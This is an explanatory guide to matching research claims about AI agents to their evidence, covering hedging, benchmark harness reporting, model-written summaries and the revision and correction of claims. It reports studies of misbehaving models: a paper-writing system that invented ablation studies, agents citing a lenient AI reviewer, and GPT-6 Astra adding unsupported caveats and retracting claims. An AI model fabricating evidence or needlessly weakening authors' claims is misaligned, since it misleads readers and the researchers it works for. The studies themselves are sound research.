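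The sentence "The memory tool raised the agent's success rate from 48% to 62%" claims too much. This can be hard to spot because both percentages are correct and the sentence is about only one agent. But "raised" implies that the tool caused the difference, which could easily be due to chance.

This wording is too weak: "Memory tools may potentially affect performance in some settings, although these results should be interpreted with caution." No result could have contradicted it, and readers can't tell from it what the agent did.

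"The memory tool had no effect" is also an overclaim, even though it sounds modest. The interval includes a gain of 30 points, which most people would call large. To claim that a tool makes no practical difference, a team needs an interval narrow enough to exclude any difference that would matter.

Oh recommends writing "ranks first on this benchmark" instead of "state-of-the-art". Oh also suggests reporting win rates and effect sizes with the ranking, since readers may take even "ranks first" to mean general superiority.

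#### Choosing which limits to include

Every experiment has dozens of limitations, and a claim that lists them all is unreadable. To decide whether a limitation belongs in the claim, the team can work out how the conclusion would change if that limitation were as serious as it could plausibly be.

Suppose the team suspects that the grader rejected correct answers on three tasks that the agent failed in both conditions. If the answers to those tasks were correct with the tool but wrong without it, the split would change from 12–5 to 15–5, and p would fall to 0.041. The team would then have to report a difference, so the possible grading errors belong next to the claim until someone checks the three tasks.

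Suppose a server failed before one run began and the team repeated that run. A different result in that run could lower p only to 0.077. The conclusion would stay the same, so the team can describe the failure in the methods section.

### What a hedge is for

Linguists call words such as "proven" boosters, the opposite of hedges. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, Thelwall (2026) summarizes work by the linguist Ken Hyland that distinguishes three kinds of certainty about a claim. Epistemic certainty is how well the evidence supports the claim, linguistic certainty is how strongly the author words it, and social certainty is how widely other researchers accept it. A hedge is accurate when it makes the linguistic certainty match the epistemic certainty.

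Researchers can match a claim to the evidence by hedging its certainty or its scope, but the two kinds of hedge aren't interchangeable. "The tool may have helped" expresses less certainty about what happened with one agent. "On these 50 tasks" limits what a claim covers, and the claim can still be quite firm within that limit. Researchers often use "may" when they need to limit scope instead, as in "Memory may make agents more capable."

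Some hedges only protect the author. "Further research is needed" is one if the author doesn't say what the research should test, and so is "these results should be interpreted with caution" if the author doesn't say why. Hyland's *Hedging in Scientific Research Articles* (1998) similarly distinguishes hedges that make a statement more accurate from "writer-oriented" hedges, which reduce the writer's personal commitment to it. A writer-oriented hedge can be honest, but it does little to help readers decide how much of the claim to believe.

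An editor can test a hedge by asking the author what doubt it expresses. If the answer is specific, such as "we ran each task only once", the editor can replace the hedge with the answer. If the author has no answer, or no evidence for the doubt, the editor can delete the hedge.

### Probability words and numbers

Authors can express how certain they are with a word such as "likely" or a number such as 70%. Words are easier to read, but people disagree about what they mean. Sherman Kent, a CIA analyst, gave an example in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964). In 1951, American intelligence officials agreed to write that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Kent had meant about a 65% chance. When he asked the colleagues who had approved the wording what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

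Some organizations have tried to solve this by publishing a scale that assigns probabilities to words. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses "likely" for a probability of at least 66%, while American intelligence agencies use it for 55% to 80%. A result with a 60% probability is therefore "likely" only on the American scale, and a result with a 95% probability is "likely" only on the IPCC's.

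A published scale helps only if readers apply it. Budescu, Por and colleagues tested this in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (2014), with members of the public in 24 countries. Readers took the IPCC's terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Their interpretations moved closer to the official meaning when the numerical range appeared next to the word, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)", which favors giving both. The study's statements were about climate, but the confusion comes from everyday words that researchers also use about agents.

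A number can also mislead if the claim misstates what it measures. The memory team's p = 0.14 is the probability of a split at least this uneven if the tool makes no difference. It doesn't mean "there is an 86% chance that the tool helps". To calculate the chance that the tool helps, the team would also have to state what it believed before the experiment.

The probability that the tool helps more often than it hurts depends heavily on what the team believed before the experiment. If the team starts by treating every possible win rate on the tasks where results differed as equally plausible, the probability is about 95%. If it starts with a 50% chance that the tool makes no difference, and otherwise treats every win rate as equally plausible, the probability is about 51%. "The tool probably helps" is therefore well supported only under the first assumption. The interval and the p-value are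 safer to report because they don't require readers to share the team's starting beliefs.

### One model, two scores on the same day

GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 show how important it can be to name the settings. In this benchmark, an agent plays turn-based puzzle games whose rules and goals it has to work out for itself, and its score depends on how efficiently it plays compared with people. ARC Prize, the foundation that created the benchmark, tested Astra in two scaffolds, which it calls harnesses, and published both results on September 3, 2026, the day OpenAI launched the model.

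According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness, where a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. It scored 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations. Comparing the two harnesses was, in effect, a much larger test of what an agent gains from better memory.

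The two headline scores also come from different reasoning levels, "max" for the 62.7% and "high" for the 99.9%. With both harnesses at "max", the scores were 62.7% and 98.6%. ARC Prize tried six reasoning levels, and the Provider Adapter led by at least 35 points at every one, so the large gap doesn't depend on the choice of level.

Smaller differences are harder to interpret because the table has one score per setting and no intervals. In the Standard harness, for example, Astra did better with no reasoning (35.2%) than with low reasoning (17.5%). The difference between 98.6% and 99.9% could easily be noise.

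#### How OpenAI and ARC Prize worded the result

OpenAI wrote in its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". The sentence gives an observation and a number but leaves out the settings. A footnote explains that OpenAI used its own harness, "which changes two settings to better match real-world performance", but doesn't give the 62.7%. Elsewhere on the page, OpenAI states that its scores are the highest achieved at any reasoning effort. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* that the draft sent to journalists gave 98.6%, the same as ARC Prize's figure at "max".

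OpenAI had a reasonable case for its choice of harness. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), published five weeks earlier, argued that the standard setup discarded the models' reasoning, including their plans, after every move. OpenAI's products keep this reasoning, so a test without it could understate how well the models work for customers.

That argument supports reporting the 99.9%, but it doesn't justify the comparison in OpenAI's table. The company put Astra's 99.9% next to 7.8% for its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran in the standard harness. In July, OpenAI had found that the two settings raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, so it had evidence that the harness accounted for some of the gap. When both models use the standard harness, Astra scores 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

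ARC Prize worded its result more carefully. It gave both scores and the difference between the harnesses in the opening sentence, and explained what each score measures. The Standard harness compares models under the same conditions, while the Provider Adapter shows how well a model does with the features its developer built for it. ARC Prize called the result "meaningful progress towards generalization", but wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". It defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human.

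ARC Prize wrote in its summary that Astra used fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of levels, but it explained only further down that this figure comes from the Provider Adapter harness. OpenAI's announcement quotes an ARC Prize representative giving the same figure without naming the harness.

A version that follows the five steps would read, "In ARC Prize's tests at maximum reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 in the standard harness and 98.6% in one that preserved its reasoning between requests." This is longer than OpenAI's sentence, but it describes the harness in the sentence itself, so anyone who copies it without footnotes will still include that information.

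#### What the press repeated

Many journalists left out the caveat. The Next Web reports in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that the comparison of 99.9% with 7.8% spread widely, and admits that its own launch coverage repeated the comparison without the caveat.

The Next Web's correction overstates the harness's role. If the score came only from the harness, Sol should have scored about the same with the same two settings, but it got 38.3% on the public games. The 99.9% came from the combination of model and harness. Later in the article, The Next Web describes what scored 99.9% more accurately, as "an assembled system".

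Axios reports in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was asked whether Astra could mark the arrival of AGI. He replied, "I think it might be about this model", but ended the briefing with the unhedged "Welcome to the AGI era", which Axios put in its headline.

### Whether hedges reach the reader

Many people now read research through summaries written by language models. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, tested whether such summaries keep the limits on a claim. They collected 4,900 summaries that ten models wrote of abstracts and articles from leading science and medical journals. They counted a conclusion as generalized if it described a whole category without a quantity, stated a result in the present tense, or recommended an action.

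The odds of a generalized conclusion were about twice as high in the models' summaries of abstracts as in the abstracts themselves. For full medical articles, the researchers also compared three of the models (GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek) with experts who had summarized the same articles for *NEJM Journal Watch*. The odds were 4.85 times as high for the models as for the experts (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). All three models had shown a clear tendency to generalize, so this ratio doesn't describe language models in general.

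The measure is also broad enough to count a summary as generalized if it changes "did not result in" to "does not increase" and the original had no such wording, although few readers would be misled. Peters and Chin-Yee compared the summaries with the original texts and didn't judge whether the broader conclusions were true.

Some of the changes removed important limits from the findings. One abstract reported that the drug dulaglutide, at two specific doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3 70B's summary left out the doses, the period and the comparison, and called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option". Peters and Chin-Yee note that the broader claims often still contained words such as "suggests" or "may". A summary can therefore sound suitably cautious even when it omits the limits on a finding's scope.

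Telling the models not to introduce inaccuracies made their summaries worse on average, roughly doubling the odds of a generalized conclusion compared with a plain request for a summary. Lowering the temperature from 0.7 to 0 reduced the odds by 76%. Users of ordinary chatbots often can't change the temperature, so checking the summary against the original is more dependable than a stricter prompt.

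Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 had a generalized conclusion. With the plain prompt, the number rose to 89 in summaries by LLaMA 3.3 70B, 65 for ChatGPT-4o and 40 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Peters and Chin-Yee write that they didn't observe the tendency to overgeneralize in Claude models, whose summaries didn't differ significantly from the originals, and they suggest using Claude for this work. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet's count doubled from 20 to 40 (p = 0.064), which is weak evidence that the tendency is absent. The memory team would make the same mistake if it wrote that its tool had no effect.

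#### Newer models and readers who see only the abstract

Peters and Chin-Yee finished testing in March 2025, so their rates shouldn't be applied to the models people use in late 2026. A later study, *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2025), included a newer model but examined how people and models interpret generics, which are statements about a whole category without a quantity, such as "Memory makes agents more capable." Members of the public judged scientific generics to be more generalizable and credible than most scientists did, and ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek rated them higher still. These results suggest that when a researcher writes a generic but means "in our sample," both people and models will misunderstand it. They don't show how often ChatGPT-5 drops limits from a summary.

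Language models may also work from only the abstract when the full article is behind a paywall. Thelwall examined whether this would give them a misleading impression. He asked GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, to rate from 1 to 10 how strongly authors stated their main result in the abstract, the discussion and the conclusions of 14,149 articles. In six of the eight journals, the average rating was lowest for the discussion. In the other two, which cover the humanities and the social sciences, the three sections got similar ratings.

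This is indirect evidence that abstracts mislead AI systems. Thelwall always gave the model the whole article, so he didn't test what it would conclude from an abstract alone, or what it would then tell a user. No human checked the ratings. Thelwall argues that this was unnecessary because the question is how a language model interprets the text, but he used only one model, and others may interpret it differently.

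Abstracts may also be losing hedges before anyone summarizes them. *SciZoom* (2026) reports that hedging language in machine-learning and language-processing abstracts fell by 22.8% after language models came into use, while assertive language stayed stable. The researchers consider this consistent with AI writing tools removing cautious wording. But the study compares two periods, and other things also changed between them. Thelwall cites a count of hedges in 2,652 articles in the journal *Science*, which found that they became less common between 1997 and 2021, mostly before such tools existed.

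Authors can't control how others summarize their work, but they can make the important limits harder to leave out. The supported sentence about the memory tool begins with 31 tasks against 24, so anyone who cuts it short will report a gain. In the abstract, the team could put the conclusion first: "We couldn't establish whether a memory tool changes how many of 50 tasks model-x solves (31 with it, 24 without; 95% interval for the difference −2 to 30 points)." Peters and Chin-Yee didn't test whether summaries are more likely to keep a limit when it comes first, but a reader who stops halfway through this sentence will still have the right conclusion.

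## What happens to claims while a draft is revised

A claim that matches the evidence can still change during revision. Coauthors suggest edits, reviewers object, and many researchers now ask a language model to improve the text. Any resulting change can bring the claim closer to the evidence or move it further away, and readers of the final version rarely see earlier drafts.

### How often claims change strength

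Researchers often post several versions of a paper on arXiv, so anyone can compare the first with the last. *A Corpus of Sentence-level Revisions in Academic Writing* (Tan and Lee, 2014) makes this comparison for papers submitted in 2011. Nearly 40% of the roughly 70,000 papers had more than one version.

Tan and Lee used a program to match sentences in the first version with sentences in the last. They took a random sample of pairs that were similar but not identical from the abstracts and introductions. Nine workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, judged whether each of 500 revisions had made the statement stronger or weaker. At least five of the nine gave the same answer for 386 pairs. They judged 194 of these revisions (50%) stronger, 93 (24%) weaker, and 99 (26%) unchanged in strength.

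The authors therefore seem to have strengthened sentences about twice as often as they weakened them. But the workers weren't experts, and agreement between them was low (kappa 0.24). They also tended to mistake detail for strength. In one pair, a mathematician had added a condition that made a theorem cover fewer cases, and most workers called the new version stronger. Workers were also instructed to count added evidence as strengthening. Some of the 194 sentences rated stronger may have been narrower or better supported than the originals, so the two-to-one ratio is weak evidence that authors tend to overclaim more as they revise.

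Adding "on 50 tasks, with model-x" to a claim about an agent narrows the claim, but some readers may take the extra detail as a sign of stronger evidence.

### Why similar texts can reach different conclusions

Software can compare thousands of papers by measuring how much of the wording changed. Tan and Lee used such a score to choose their sentence pairs. To calculate it, software finds the longest sequence of words that two sentences share in the same order, gives rare words more weight, and divides the sequence's weight by the total weight of the heavier sentence. Identical sentences score 1. Every pair in the sample scored above 0.5, yet 74% of the 386 pairs with a majority answer had changed in strength.

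The score can stay high even when a revision reverses a claim. Suppose the memory team's first draft says, "The experiment has established that the memory tool changes the success rate on these tasks." The team then inserts "not" after "has". If every word has equal weight, the two sentences share 15 of 16 words and score 0.94, although they reach opposite conclusions. Conversely, a team can rewrite a whole paragraph for clarity without changing its claim.

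Finding a changed conclusion therefore requires someone to read both versions. In *Tracking changes between preprint posting and journal publication during a pandemic*, Brierley and colleagues (2022) compared the abstracts of biomedical preprints with those of the published articles. The main conclusions had changed in 17.2% of the papers about COVID-19 and in 7.2% of the others. These rates come from biomedical research in the first months of a pandemic, so they may not hold for experiments on agents.

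### Two versions of one agent study

Kirgis and colleagues posted their study of research agents in July 2026 and a lightly revised version in August, less than two weeks later.

| Kind of change | What changed in the second version |
|---|---|
| Number | No score, count or other result changed. |
| Scope | Several passages now refer to "AI research" instead of "AI R&D", which also includes development. A new footnote describes similar work in the natural sciences. |
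| Explanation | A result from a board game now supports the explanation that the agents lacked creative problem-solving. |
| Certainty | The abstract and the main conclusions are as firm as before. |

The changes are minor. The narrower wording suits the evidence, because the agents completed nearly all the engineering and failed at the research. But the team didn't use it everywhere. The abstract still presents the method as a way to measure "progress towards AI R&D automation". The footnote specifies which part of the method is new. In the other project, the originals were already published, and the experts who compared the AI-written papers with the originals hadn't written the originals themselves.

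In Epoch AI's board-game experiment, leading models could keep notes on what they had learned, but they played no better after 30 trials. This result fits a lack of creativity, poor reasoning and early fixation equally well, so it doesn't help settle the coauthors' disagreement.

One small inconsistency remained after the revision. Both versions give the number of times the agents' own reviewers rejected their drafts as "dozens" in the introduction and 15 in the results, but a chart lists 14 reviews. The finding still holds, because all 14 were rejections.

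### Caveats in place of repairs

The agents in that study revised their papers much more heavily than the human team revised its own. The personality paper scored 3 out of 10 in its first review, which listed 10 weaknesses. It scored 4 out of 10 in each of the next three, which listed 12, 16 and then 20 weaknesses. The alarm paper scored 4 out of 10 in all ten of its reviews.

The agents fixed some problems. For example, after the score of 3 out of 10, the personality agent ran stronger experiments that the reviewer had asked for. But when reviewers objected to the basic design, the agents mostly narrowed their claims and added caveats. In one of the last reviews of the personality paper, the reviewer complained of "a 40-line hedged block that argues with hypothetical reviewers".

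Viet Nguyen, who graded the other paper, praised its honesty and wrote that it did an excellent job of stating, and "sometimes overstating", its limitations. He still gave it the lowest possible score. The caveats elsewhere in the paper couldn't make up for its conclusion that no method could work, which it based on the failure of a few.

A caveat may be the only honest answer when a team has run out of time or money, but these agents had spent less than half of their budgets for model use and could have tried more. Kirgis and colleagues think that part of the problem was that the agents prioritized poorly. The AI reviews contained many of the objections that human experts later raised, but mixed them with minor complaints, and the agents gave both similar weight. The agents also relied too much on the most lenient reviewing tool, which had recommended accepting early drafts, and cited its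 recommendation in their final reports.

Before adding a caveat, a team can ask whether it has the resources to run an experiment that would make the caveat unnecessary. If it does, the team should be able to defend adding the caveat instead of running the experiment.

### Defensive writing by language models

In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models add this kind of caution when they revise text for people. They call a change defensive if it narrows or questions a claim and nothing in the material the model received supports the change.

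The researchers considered two explanations for why the model makes claims more cautious when it revises a draft. It may be correcting overstated claims, in which case it should leave well-supported ones alone. Or it may be writing for an imagined reviewer, in which case the caution should depend on whether the request mentions review.

#### How the study counts

The team took 77 paragraphs from 20 computer science papers posted on arXiv before ChatGPT's release. The paragraphs compared the work with earlier research, stated its contributions, analyzed results or discussed what they meant. Twelve models revised each paragraph: eight from the GPT family, two Claude models, one DeepSeek model and one Grok model. The team gave each model only the paragraph and a sentence about where it appeared, and asked for a revision that would hold up under peer review at a leading conference.

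A separate DeepSeek model then labeled every sentence without knowing who had written it. Three kinds of sentence counted as ungrounded qualifications:

- Statements that the results don't show something, or instructions on how to read them
- Doubts about a limitation or missing check that the source doesn't mention
- Vague limits such as "in the evaluated settings", with no settings named

The main measure is the number of these sentences per 100 words. If a 250-word paragraph contains three, its rate is 100 × 3 / 250, or 1.2. Limitations that do appear in the source don't count.

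The same DeepSeek model listed the authors' claims and recorded what happened to each. It counted a claim as softened if the revision weakened it or limited it to the tested settings. It counted a claim as retracted if the revision stated that the claim was false or unproven, or that only a narrower version held.

The researchers checked the labels by planting sentences whose correct label they knew. The coder caught 97% of the ungrounded qualifications and wrongly flagged 6% of the ordinary claims and limitations. Its agreement with a second coder, measured by kappa, was 0.66. Agreement on which claims a model had retracted was lower, so the retraction rates are less certain.

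The first category is also broad. Its wording could cover "the experiment didn't establish that the tool changes the success rate", which is what the memory team should write. The team coded the authors' original paragraphs the same way, so the difference between the original and revised rates is more informative than either rate alone.

#### What the models did

| Writer | Ungrounded qualifications per 100 words, result analysis | Same, discussion | Claims softened | Claims retracted |
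|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original authors | 0.04 | 0.00 | | |
| GPT-4o | 0.04 | 0.00 | 15% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.47 | 0.32 | 28% | 0.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.30 | 1.32 | 38% | 7.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 12% | 0.4% |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.18 | 0.54 | 17% | 1.0% |

The older GPT versions added almost none. The rate rose with GPT-5.4 and more clearly from GPT-5.5, and GPT-6 Astra had by far the highest rate. Astra was also the only model that often retracted claims, with at least one retraction in about 40% of the result-analysis paragraphs. The trend may partly reflect reasoning effort, which the team set to high for GPT-5.1 and later versions. Each model also revised each paragraph only once.

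Liao and colleagues tested whether Astra was cautious because it couldn't see the evidence. They prepared sheets that listed the method and every reported result for 16 of the papers, without the authors' interpretations, and had the models write paragraphs from the sheets alone. Astra added fewer ungrounded qualifications than when it revised, but still more than any other model, at 0.52 per 100 words in result analysis and 0.98 in discussion. Giving Astra the results therefore wouldn't be enough to stop it from adding ungrounded qualifications.

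#### The effect of the prompt

In another experiment, the team varied the request. Six models received the first five requests below, and three of those models also received the last two.

| Request | Ungrounded qualifications |
|---|---|
| Polish the text (three versions) | About as few as in the authors' originals |
| Make it hold up under peer review | A clear rise from GPT-5.5 onwards |
| The same, with a warning that reviewers are harsh | Similar or higher |
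| Maximize the chance of acceptance | Far fewer than when the prompt named a reviewer's concerns |
| Address the concerns a reviewer is likely to raise | The most, with a rise even for GPT-4o and Claude Opus 5.5 |
| Make it scientifically accurate | As many as for peer review in GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, and about 80% as many in Astra |
| State each claim as strongly as the evidence warrants | Fewer than for accuracy in Astra, but far more than for polishing |

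Imagined criticism led to the most added qualifications, but any request to check the claims also led to more, even when it didn't mention reviewers. A researcher who just wants better English should ask only for polishing.

#### Three rounds of review and revision

In another test, each model reviewed a paragraph, revised it to answer its own review, and repeated this twice more. The prompt ruled out new experiments. The table shows the share of the authors' original claims that each model had retracted after each round.

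| Writer | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 10.8% | 14.5% | 10.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.3% | 24.3% | 19.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 25.3% | 21.4% | 17.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1.2% | 2.5% | 4.6% |

Before revision, one paper included the claim that "this network has better stability properties". The revised text read, "we therefore do not claim that the proposed formulation has better stability properties".

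Most of the retractions happened in the first round. Retractions by GPT models didn't rise steadily with more rounds, and Astra's share fell. But the paragraphs grew to two or three times their original length, and the number of ungrounded qualifications in each kept rising. At Astra's final rate of 1.67 per 100 words, a paragraph that grew from 100 to 250 words would contain about four.

Some of this caution comes from the experiment's design. The prompt told the models to answer the review, and doubts from that review counted as ungrounded because no evidence supported them. The comparison with Claude Opus 5.5 is more informative because that model followed the same procedure but retracted far fewer claims. Three of the models hardly retracted anything when they only polished the text for three rounds.

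#### Whether the caution was justified

A qualification can be right even if a single paragraph doesn't support it, so two PhD students read the full papers to check the revisions Astra made under the prompt about reviewers' concerns. They judged 58 claims, including all 46 that the DeepSeek model had marked as retracted, without knowing which model or prompt had produced the text.

Both students found that Astra had changed 48 of the 58 claims. They agreed that 28 of the changes were justified and 10 were unnecessary. For the other 10, they disagreed or at least one of them couldn't tell. Astra was right in all 20 cases where both students considered the original claim overstated or contradicted by the paper, and wrong in all four where both considered it well supported.

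The students were less likely than the DeepSeek model to call a change a retraction, and agreed on only 18 retractions. They found 13 of these justified and one unnecessary. None of the 18 withdrew a claim that both students considered well supported. Astra's outright retractions therefore mostly corrected overstatements or explanations that the paper hadn't tested.

One of the unnecessary changes concerned plain-language summaries from the journal *eLife*. The authors had found that these summaries simplified the research more, and readability scores elsewhere in their paper confirmed this. Astra hadn't seen those scores and wrote that "authorship and length alone do not establish the degree of simplification".

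The added qualifications did worse than the retractions. The students checked 60 of them, and both judged 36 redundant, meaning not wrong but adding nothing new for a careful reader. Often the original had already limited the claim. Both judged 16 justified and three wrong. These totals combine three models and don't give a separate rate for Astra, since 36 of the 60 qualifications came from Astra and 12 each from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5.

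Each explanation is therefore partly right. Astra corrected many claims that needed it, but also surrounded them with unnecessary caution. An author who accepts all of its changes gets both the corrections and the extra caution, while one who rejects them all keeps the overstated originals.

#### AI reviewers and human readers

To see who benefits from the added caution, Liao and colleagues also had two language models review paragraphs that a model had either polished or revised to answer reviewers' concerns. On a scale from 1 to 10, the reviewing models scored Astra's cautious versions 1.22 points higher overall and 1.84 points higher for soundness, even though they criticized these versions more often for being too cautious.

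These versions differed in more than their caution, so the team had Grok 4.7 delete only the qualifications from 144 paragraphs that four models had revised. The overall score fell by 0.82 points and soundness by 1.12. Lost content may explain part of the drop, since scores fell further when Grok removed more words. Even so, the result suggests that AI reviewers give higher scores for the qualifications themselves, including many that add nothing. A researcher who revises a paper with one model until another gives it a high score may be selecting for caution.

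Human readers reacted differently. Four PhD students read 20 paragraphs of result analysis and discussion, each in either the polished or the cautious version by Astra.

| Rating | Polished | Cautious |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of reading (1 to 7) | 5.75 | 5.05 |
| Effort needed (1 to 7) | 2.55 | 3.60 |
| How easy it was to find the main claim (1 to 7) | 6.10 | 5.78 |
| How certain the authors seemed (1 to 5) | 4.35 | 3.38 |

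The study had only four readers, all in computer science, so its results are only an early sign of how readers in general would respond. The four answered every comprehension question correctly for both versions, so the questions were too easy to show whether the qualifications affected understanding. The study also compared whole revisions, so something other than the qualifications may have made the text harder to read. The lower rating for certainty isn't necessarily a drawback, because authors who have overclaimed should sound less certain.

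None of the paragraphs came from reports on AI agents, and the team didn't test Claude Opus 4.8, the model that wrote most of the papers for Kirgis and colleagues. In both studies, models asked to satisfy a critic often changed the wording when the criticism called for evidence.

### Invented experiments and borrowed answers

Making up missing evidence in response to criticism is worse than adding caveats, because readers can at least see caveats. *Jr. AI Scientist* (2025), a study of a system that writes research papers, reports that the system invented ablation studies, which are experiments that remove one part of a method at a time to see what each contributes. Reviewers often ask for these studies. A reader can't tell from the text that one was invented, but a coauthor can by looking for the runs behind it.

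A model can also react too strongly to thin evidence. After their pilots, Kirgis and colleagues asked Claude Fable 5 to improve the scaffold so that the agents wouldn't repeat their failures. The model gave too much weight to a single case and made broad changes to the rules, none of which seemed to solve the underlying problems.

In *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents* (2026), 150 agents analyzed the same data, and their estimates converged after they saw highly rated papers. This kind of agreement doesn't confirm the estimates, because agents that copy a method from the same paper also copy its mistakes. To measure how much the result depends on the analyst, a team should record every estimate before the agents see one another's work or an example of a good answer, and report the spread of those estimates.

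### A procedure for revising a claim

The memory team can guard against most of these problems with a table that links each claim to its evidence. It would use the table in four steps:

1. Before revising, list each claim and the exact score file, calculation or transcript that supports it.
2. For every change of strength, write down the reason. The reason could be new evidence, an error, or a better fit with the existing evidence. "The reviewer asked for it" only explains why the team looked at the sentence again.
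3. If a criticism concerns the design, decide whether to repair the experiment, narrow the claim or withdraw it.
4. Check the final wording against the original results.

Suppose the team has written three drafts of its claim.

**Draft 1:** "Memory makes agents more capable."

Draft 2 reads, "In a registered test on 50 tasks, model-x solved 31 with a memory tool and 24 without it, a difference of 14 percentage points (95% interval −2 to 30). With one run per task in each condition, the experiment didn't establish that the tool changes the success rate."

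A reviewer then objects that the sample is small and asks whether the agent even used its notes. The team gives the paragraph to a language model and asks it to address these concerns.

**Draft 3:** "Model-x solved somewhat more tasks with the memory tool. However, these results don't show that the agent used its notes, and the tool may have corrupted some runs. We therefore make no claim about the tool's effect."

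| Change | Reason given | What the evidence shows | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft 2 replaces "agents" with "model-x" and names the 50 tasks | Better fit with the evidence | The team tested one agent on 50 tasks | Keep |
| Draft 2 replaces "more capable" with a difference and an interval | The registered decision rule | 12 tasks went better with the tool and 5 went worse, p = 0.14 | Keep |
| Draft 3 replaces the numbers with "somewhat more" | None | The score file has 31 and 24 | Restore the numbers |
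| Draft 3 doubts that the agent used its notes | The reviewer's question | In at least one run, the agent read back a file path from its notes | Delete, and count the runs in which it read its notes |
| Draft 3 suggests that the tool corrupted runs | None | No transcript, score or known fault points to this | Delete |
| Draft 3 makes no claim about the effect | The small sample | The interval in draft 2 already reflects the sample size | Restore draft 2 |

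The team ends up with draft 2 and a count of the runs in which the agent read its notes. This answers the reviewer's question with evidence the team already had, and takes only a search through 50 transcripts.

The objection about sample size is fair, and rewording the claim won't answer it. If the team can run roughly 140 new tasks, the sample size from the power analysis, it should register a new test on them and report both results. It shouldn't add 90 tasks to the first 50 and test the total at the 5% level. That would create a second opportunity for a false positive, and if the tool had no effect, the overall chance of one could rise to nearly 9%.

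For the final check, someone who didn't write the draft recounts the solved tasks from the score file and repeats the calculation. That person then checks that the numbers match in the abstract, the text and the tables, since authors often correct a number in one place and forget the others. If the recount gives a different number, the team goes back to the table and reviews every claim that relied on the old number.

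## Correcting a published claim and recording the change

Once a report is public, other people repeat its claims in articles, forecasts and papers, and most never open the report again. Researchers who find an error therefore have to correct the claim and reach the people who rely on the old version.

### A procedure for corrections

Suppose a reader writes to the memory team two months after publication to point out that the grader rejected correct answers on three tasks because the answers ended with an extra line break. In the published scores, the agent failed all three tasks both with and without the tool.

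The team can handle this in five steps:

1. Decide whether the fault affects the number, the scope or the explanation.
2. Recompute every result that depends on the faulty part.
3. Notify readers in the places where they met the claim, such as the abstract, a leaderboard or a social media thread.
4. Keep the old version available, with its date and a note that a newer one exists.
5. State which conclusions survive, which don't, and which are now in doubt.

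This fault affects the reported success rates. The team should run the repaired grader on all 100 runs, because rechecking only the failures could only raise the score. Suppose the agent's answers to the three tasks were correct in both conditions, and the team finds no other errors. The agent then solved 34 tasks with the tool and 27 without it, instead of 31 and 24. The tool still helped on 12 tasks and hurt on 5, so the 14-point difference, its interval and the p-value stay the same. The team can report that both success rates rise by 6 points and that the conclusion has not changed.

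If the answers had been correct only with the tool, the team would have had to reverse its conclusion. A team can't know whether its conclusion holds until it recomputes the results, so it shouldn't announce "the findings are unaffected" on the day it hears about the bug.

Some corrections clarify or narrow a claim without changing any numbers. On January 22, METR (2026) published a note on its time-horizon paper by one of the paper's main authors, who still believed the core results but thought many people overstated their precision and drew conclusions the evidence didn't fully support. A model's time horizon measures task difficulty by how long the tasks take people, but some readers thought it was how long the model could work on its own. METR also narrowed the title of the paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), by changing "Long Tasks" to "Long Software Tasks".

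### METR's new task suite

METR has revised its time horizons twice in ways that changed the numbers, each time for a different reason. On January 29, 2026, METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, for which it remeasured 14 of its 33 models on a new set of tasks. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, which brought the total from 170 to 228. Most of the tasks it removed or updated had confusing descriptions, were easy to cheat on or had scoring errors. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, though METR had timed people on only 5 of those 31 and estimated the rest.

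| Model | 50% time horizon on the old tasks, in minutes (95% interval) | On the new tasks | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110 to 1,268) | 320 (170 to 729) | +11% |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68 to 281) | 214 (117 to 480) | +55% |
| o3 | 94 (48 to 165) | 121 (74 to 201) | +29% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 (4.0 to 16.1) | 3.6 (1.6 to 7.5) | −57% |

Progress now looks faster because the estimated horizons of newer models rose and those of older models fell. The estimated doubling time fell from 165 to 131 days for the period since 2023, and from 109 to 89 days for the period since 2024. The estimate for the whole period since 2019 stayed at about 196 days, but METR reused its old values for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 instead of measuring them again, so the old and new long-run estimates were bound to be similar.

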